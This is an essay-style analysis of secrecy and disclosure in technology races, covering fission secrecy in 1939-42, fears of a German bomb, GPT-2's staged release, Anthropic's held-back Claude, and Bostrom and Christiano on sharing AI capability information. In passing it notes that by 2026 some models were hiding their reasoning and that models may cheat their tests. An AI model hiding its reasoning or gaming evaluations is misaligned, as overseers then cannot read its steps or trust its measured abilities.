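News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they had both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

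Szilard then acted on something close to a rumour. A secretary had opened another physicist's telegram by mistake, and Szilard learned that it described experiments by Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris as secret. He concluded that Joliot-Curie was working on fission. It isn't clear what the telegram was about, but he happened to be right.

On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He didn't ask for anything definite, but promised to send a telegram if the Americans agreed on a plan. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was studying fission, as he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. The French waited several weeks, heard nothing more and published their finding that fission releases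 neutrons.

They believed that they were competing with scientists everywhere. According to Weart, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment.

#### The French refusal

The Columbia physicists had also found the neutrons, but they asked their journal to hold their papers back. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a proposal to the French. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, which would prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would receive copies. Two prominent British physicists promised to support the plan.

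Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement. As far as he knew, only two refugees supported it. His team expected nuclear power long before any bomb and needed to publish first to raise money for it. They also thought copies would reach Germany anyway.

A mistake in the press made it easier for the French to refuse a secrecy pact. Science Service, an American news agency, had reported that a team in Washington had observed the neutrons. But the team had seen only the few neutrons that the fragments of a split nucleus give off seconds later, which aren't enough to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard tried to explain this, but the French thought the secret was already out. Later that month Joliot-Curie wrote that he agreed with a pact in principle, but that it would have to include every laboratory capable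 of the work.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so their paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The Columbia group had estimated about two. George Thomson, a British physicist, decided to warn his government. Three German scientists wrote to their government in two separate letters, and the paper may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union. According to Weart, the French results set off official research in Britain and Germany.

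Secrecy would probably have delayed the atomic bomb programmes rather than prevented them. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, it was common knowledge in 1939 that an enormously destructive bomb had come closer.

### The secret about carbon

Before the war, the French group and Fermi's group had used each other's results. Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot-Curie's colleagues, called this "collaboration by publication" in an interview published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The collaboration ended when war broke out in September 1939. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States, which was still neutral, mostly continued.

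Szilard withheld his own calculations for a reactor in February 1940. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing, because they had not yet established reputations. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made it a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that they split uranium more easily. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he agreed when a senior colleague asked.

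German physicists made their own measurements later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They used heavy water as a moderator instead and never had enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some historians are less sure, because German officials may have known that purer carbon would work and rejected it as too expensive. Secrecy probably slowed work on the German reactor, but it was only one of several obstacles.

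Americans went on publishing other useful results until June 1940, when two physicists at Berkeley described a step towards making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. They had not noticed the connection between their work and a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks, and without any government order, American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive work. Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed, largely because France was collapsing and few physicists still thought of fission as ordinary science.

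### What a Soviet physicist inferred from the silence

*Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) recounts that in April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission. Flerov correctly inferred that scientists in those countries were working on it secretly, and he urged Stalin to investigate. TIME also reported during the war that American physicists had so little new work to publish openly that their main journal had gone from two issues a month to one.

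Stalin started a small atomic bomb project within a year of Flerov's letter. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought the letter might have played some role. The archive entry for a letter by Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, attributes the decision to pressure from Soviet scientists and to intelligence about the Anglo-American work. Spies could describe the American work, which Flerov could only show was under way.

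Openness had also given Soviet scientists arguments for a military programme. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) argued for one mainly from papers published abroad. Western physicists could therefore help such advocates either by publishing or by suddenly stopping. An early agreement not to publish might have avoided both, since nobody would have noticed silence on a subject that had hardly appeared in print.

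In October 2026, some people noticed that OpenAI's list of mathematical papers left out cryptography, and they were also right that there was something to find. But a missing subject shows only that someone considers it sensitive. Flerov noticed the silence in German journals too, although Germany was not close to building a bomb.

### The German bomb that the Allies feared

American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about their work, but assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and had started earlier.

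The United States was then moving from research to building a bomb. At about the same time, Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort to be a priority and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. Each side assumed that its rival saw the problem as it did. Secrecy sped up the American programme, because the Americans had become convinced that they could build a bomb and feared that the Germans were building one. It also helped keep the German programme small, because the Germans thought a bomb was too hard for them to build and didn't worry much about the Americans.

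By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he couldn't rely on this while any doubt remained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, examined captured papers and found that Germany had no bomb. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later description of this evidence as "irrefutable", but Wellerstein writes that even Goudsmit wanted confirmation at the time.

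Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear that Germany had no bomb to deter. Fear of a German bomb had helped start and speed up the project, but the project could continue without it.

*Are you really in a race?*, by Haydn Belfield, describes the American atomic bomb project as a sprint based on a mistake and warns AI researchers against making another. That description is fair for the project's last two years but less so for 1939 to 1942, when German physicists knew about as much as the Americans did. Their government might have decided to pursue a bomb, and Americans couldn't have known whether it would. More practical advice, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), is to gather as much intelligence as possible about a rival's abilities and intentions and assess it soberly.

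The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed the world that an atomic bomb could work. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its project and tested a bomb in August 1949. American experts had thought 1953 was the earliest likely date for a Soviet test, according to Houghton. Soviet spies had also obtained details of the American design, so it is hard to tell how much the bombing itself sped up the work.

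These events involved three kinds of information that work differently in a race.

| What rivals learn about | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A method | Carbon absorbs few neutrons | They can skip an experiment or avoid a mistake. |
| A capability | An atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima | They know the goal is achievable and may spend more on it. |
| An unconfirmed claim | Germany may be ahead | They may hurry, but they learn nothing about how to do the work. |

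### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI made an early attempt to disclose an AI capability while withholding the system itself. Its language model GPT-2 could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. On 14 February OpenAI published examples of the model's writing and a paper on how it worked, but released only a much smaller version. The company said it was worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale.

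OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped the delay would give people time to discuss the risks. The press reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of using safety to attract publicity. Withholding the model probably made it more famous than an ordinary release would have.

| Date in 2019 | Release or announcement |
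|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases a version with 124 million parameters |
| May | OpenAI releases a version with 355 million |
| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, says he has reproduced the full model |
| 20 August | OpenAI releases a version with 774 million |
| 22 August | Two Brown University graduates release their own 1.5-billion-parameter version |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases the full model |

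Leahy planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. He decided that overriding another group's safety decision would set a bad example, even if this model was harmless. His copy was also weaker than the original. The Brown graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, estimated that theirs would cost about $50,000 in computing time, and released it partly to show how easy the work was. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2.

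The policy therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. It did little to slow competing developers, who had the paper and could see from the examples that a larger model was worth building. In August Nvidia announced a language model more than five times as large. OpenAI said in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the delay helped or that the danger was small from the start.

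OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers. This restriction gave Leahy and others a reason to compete, and in 2020 they founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent.

### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

Anthropic tried something closer to Szilard's plan in 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 (the press reported that training ended that summer) and chosen to "prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up AI progress, and was careful about demonstrating what its best models could do. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

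Anthropic had made some of its work public in April 2022, when it published a paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, along with some of the data. Rivals could learn a good deal about its method from the paper and data, but not when it might launch a product.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in the summer of 2022 probably postponed the public race by a few months. If Anthropic had released it then and it had become as popular as ChatGPT did, Google might have declared its code red before autumn. But the rumour about Anthropic's chatbot helped to prompt OpenAI to release ChatGPT that November. Anthropic had decided against an early release, but its silence couldn't reassure OpenAI, because the rumour made a release seem imminent.

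This is one case, and OpenAI had other reasons to release a chatbot. It still illustrates a weakness of holding back alone. A developer that keeps its model off the market can't easily prove that it intends to continue doing so.

### Bostrom on information hazards and openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A "data hazard" comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An "attention hazard" arises when people draw attention to something already known, because this may help an attacker pick it out from everything else.

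An existence proof is mainly an idea hazard, and a rumour can also be one if it is true. False rumours fall outside the definition, which covers only true information, but they can provoke the same rush, and keeping real discoveries secret doesn't prevent them.

OpenAI's founding in December 2015, with openness as part of its identity, prompted a debate about how much AI developers should share. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that people in AI safety disagreed, and that many feared secrecy would concentrate power in a few hands. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, worked through the consequences most carefully.

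Bostrom thinks that a developer that decides on its own to share more of its basic research would probably speed up progress, because others could use the results immediately instead of repeating the work. A rule requiring all developers to share might slow progress, since companies invest less in research when competitors can copy their discoveries. They would still have some reason to do research, partly because copying takes time and many of the best researchers prefer employers that let them publish. Szilard's proposed salary supplement was meant to solve the same recruitment problem.

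He worries more about how close the race becomes than about its speed. If developers all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can stay near the front. Suppose a leader needs six months to make a finished system safe. With a one-year lead, it can do the work and still be first, but with a two-month lead, it has to choose between safety and winning. In a close race, a developer is also at a disadvantage if its safety measures make its system slower.

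Sharing also has advantages. It makes it less likely that a small group will control the technology, which was one of OpenAI's stated aims, and it lets outsiders find safety problems that the developer has overlooked. Bostrom therefore favours sharing safety techniques and being open about goals, but is much more doubtful about sharing code and methods for the most advanced systems. He thinks openness about capabilities has a "mixed effect" because it helps governments and the public prepare but, in some models, makes competitors race harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues later showed that the result about competitors depends on how decisive small leads are.

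He also points out that developers might disclose capabilities only to selected audiences. Anthropic and OpenAI went further in December 2026, when they told the public about their cryptographic findings but not their methods. The announcement gave anyone who wanted to attack older encryption reason to think that AI could help.

### The case for telling people what models can do

In July 2023 Paul Christiano, who had founded the research centre from which METR later emerged, published *Thoughts on sharing information*. He argued that people should share information about what existing AI systems can and cannot do, even if this attracts investment. He was mainly writing about agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task step by step.

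Christiano mainly argues that people can't prepare for AI abilities they don't know about. A developer that underestimates its model will protect it poorly against theft and may evaluate it with tests the model can cheat on. Politicians are also more likely to act when the abilities are clear. The people doing most to speed up AI already use the best models every day, so they learn less from a published evaluation than outsiders do.

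He also thought speeding up did less harm than it seemed to. If better information brings progress forward by a day now, researchers use up some easy improvements they would otherwise have made later, which slows later progress. He guessed that this slowdown would regain about half a day, and that a day close to dangerous AI was worth perhaps twice as much as a day in 2023, because people would use it better. On those numbers, the gain and loss cancel out. If no time were regained, the whole day would be lost, and if 0.9 days were regained, the trade would be clearly worthwhile. He put the total benefits of sharing at 5 to 10 times the harm, and called this a wild guess.

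A few months later, the funder Open Philanthropy was about to pay for more measurement of what language models could do. A staff member asked 47 experienced people working on AI risk whether this would do more good than harm. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* reports that 30 replied, 25 of them positively. The staff member considered faster progress harmful in itself but expected the benefits to outweigh that harm. The survey is useful evidence of what specialists thought, but they were estimating the same unknown quantities as Christiano.

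#### Objections

Critics replied that warning people only helps if they have a workable plan for responding, and that nobody had one. Politicians might learn that a model was dangerous and still let companies build the next one, while investors already know how to respond to an impressive result. Critics of wider disclosure also argue that details about an unreleased model can point rivals to the right line of research and help them raise money, and that outsiders who get access to the model can train their own models on its answers. They see the main dispute as how much all this would speed rivals up.

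Google declared a code red even though it already had a comparable chatbot, which counts against part of Christiano's argument. Experts can learn a lot about demand from publicity, even if they learn little about a model's abilities.

The American government's response to Claude Mythos supports his claim about politicians. But much of what persuaded officials was private, so governments may be able to get the benefit without competitors getting the same information.

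Christiano also thought agents were a relatively safe form of AI because people could read and judge each step, but this part of the argument has held up poorly. One commenter agreed that sharing information was probably good but expected developers to rely more on trial-and-error training over long tasks. Developers did so with o1 and R1, and by 2026 some models were hiding their reasoning. Christiano's case for measurement can still hold, because there is more reason to test what systems can do when they are harder to read.

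### Did warnings about AI help start AI companies?

Szilard tried to keep fission secret, but in summer 1939 he and Albert Einstein also warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. Their warning led to the first official American committee on uranium. Some people think warnings about AI have had a similar effect, by convincing ambitious people that the technology is important and that they should build it before somebody worse does.

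The founders' own statements support this. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through a 2010 conference organised by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky was one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's book on the dangers of superintelligence in 2014 and co-founded OpenAI the next year. Bostrom quotes Musk's explanation that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic.

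Altman had reasons to exaggerate, since his remark was partly a joke at a critic's expense. But private emails that emerged in a lawsuit show that in 2015, before he had a company to defend, he told Musk that AI was probably impossible to stop and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.

It is harder to show that the warnings made AI arrive sooner, because there would have been a commercial race without them. In 2012 Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for a three-person company that Geoffrey Hinton had set up with two students after their neural network won an image-recognition contest. Google bought it for $44 million. Most of the bidders wanted better products, and Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 while working on translation.

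The warnings probably had more effect on who joined the race and on how early a developer bet heavily on large language models. OpenAI made that bet while Google, which had more money and researchers, was still cautious about releasing a chatbot. If Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, was right that Google would have launched one a few months later anyway, OpenAI had only a modest effect on when the first popular chatbot appeared. But Google might not have been so close to launching one without the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, so his estimate may leave out much of OpenAI's influence.

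### Evidence from patents, drugs and proteins

Economists have measured some of these effects in other fields. Most of their studies are about the publication of methods, and none is about an unconfirmed rumour.

Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu studied a change in American patent law in *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023). The patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent. From 29 November 2000, it had to publish most new applications 18 months after filing, which brought disclosure forward by about two years on average. To separate the law's effect from other trends, they compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, because the law did not affect the European ones.

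After the change, later inventors cited American patents more often and sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less, which suggests companies were avoiding work others had already done. Companies in fields where patents took longer to grant gained more from early publication, and those with waits one standard deviation longer increased research spending by about 4 percent. Earlier disclosure therefore seems to have sped up research. The result may not fully apply to AI, because an inventor who publishes a patent application can still get the exclusive right to use the invention, while an AI developer that publishes a training method usually gives it away.

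Daniel Gross examined enforced secrecy in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, many for radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Inventors could not disclose their work or apply for patents abroad until the government lifted the orders, mostly at the end of the war. Gross found that the orders kept the technology out of public view, but also led to fewer later inventions that built on it and probably made it harder to sell. Companies moved some of their patenting into other fields, a shift that lasted until at least 1960.

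This is good evidence that secrecy can slow a field, but weaker evidence that it slows a race, because the armed forces could still use the inventions while civilian researchers went without them. An AI developer that keeps a method private can similarly continue its own work while everyone else slows down, which widens any lead it already had.

Two studies of competing companies give more direct evidence about the effect of publicising a capability. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Josh Lerner followed makers of computer disk drives from 1971 to 1988. He measured how much data each company could fit on a given area of disk, and found that companies behind the leader were more likely to improve their drives than the leader was. The followers knew roughly how far behind they were, because they could buy the leader's product and examine it. This counts against the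 discouragement effect, at least where followers can examine the leader's product and have a realistic chance of matching it. AI companies are in a similar position when they can test a rival's released model, but not when they have only heard about an internal one.

*Racing to Invest?* (1994), by the economists Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson, used internal records from ten large drug companies and found little evidence of racing. Companies' spending on the same type of research was only weakly related once the economists allowed for scientific opportunities that affected everyone. Without that adjustment, companies responding separately to the same discovery could have looked as if they were chasing one another. A company's research also tended to be more productive when its rivals' research was going well, probably because it learned from them.

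Drug companies may react less to one another than AI companies do. Several drugs for the same disease can each make money, and a company can't quickly move a team of heart specialists to cancer. AI developers, by contrast, use similar methods and sell similar products. The study is still a reason not to treat every new AI model as a response to the last one, since new chips or a widely read paper could lead several companies to do the same thing at once.

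In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied how expected competition affects the quality of research. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which records objective measures of each structure's accuracy. Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone had solved its structure. The most promising proteins attracted more teams, which finished faster and produced less accurate structures. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that it was due to competition and not simply to the important proteins being harder to solve.

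Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing the effect of a rumour. Biologists often don't know whether another team is working on the same protein, but they can guess that one probably is, and that is enough to make them hurry. AI developers can likewise cut corners because of a rival they only suspect. However, a badly tested model can do much more harm than an inaccurate protein structure, which another team can correct later.

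In a companion study, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein measured what biologists lost when another team published first. The slower team's paper was 2.5 percent less likely to be published and received about 20 percent fewer citations, a smaller penalty than the biologists they surveyed had expected. Biologists were therefore probably hurrying partly because they overestimated how much they would lose by coming second. An AI developer can make the same mistake about coming second, even when the rumour about its rival is true.
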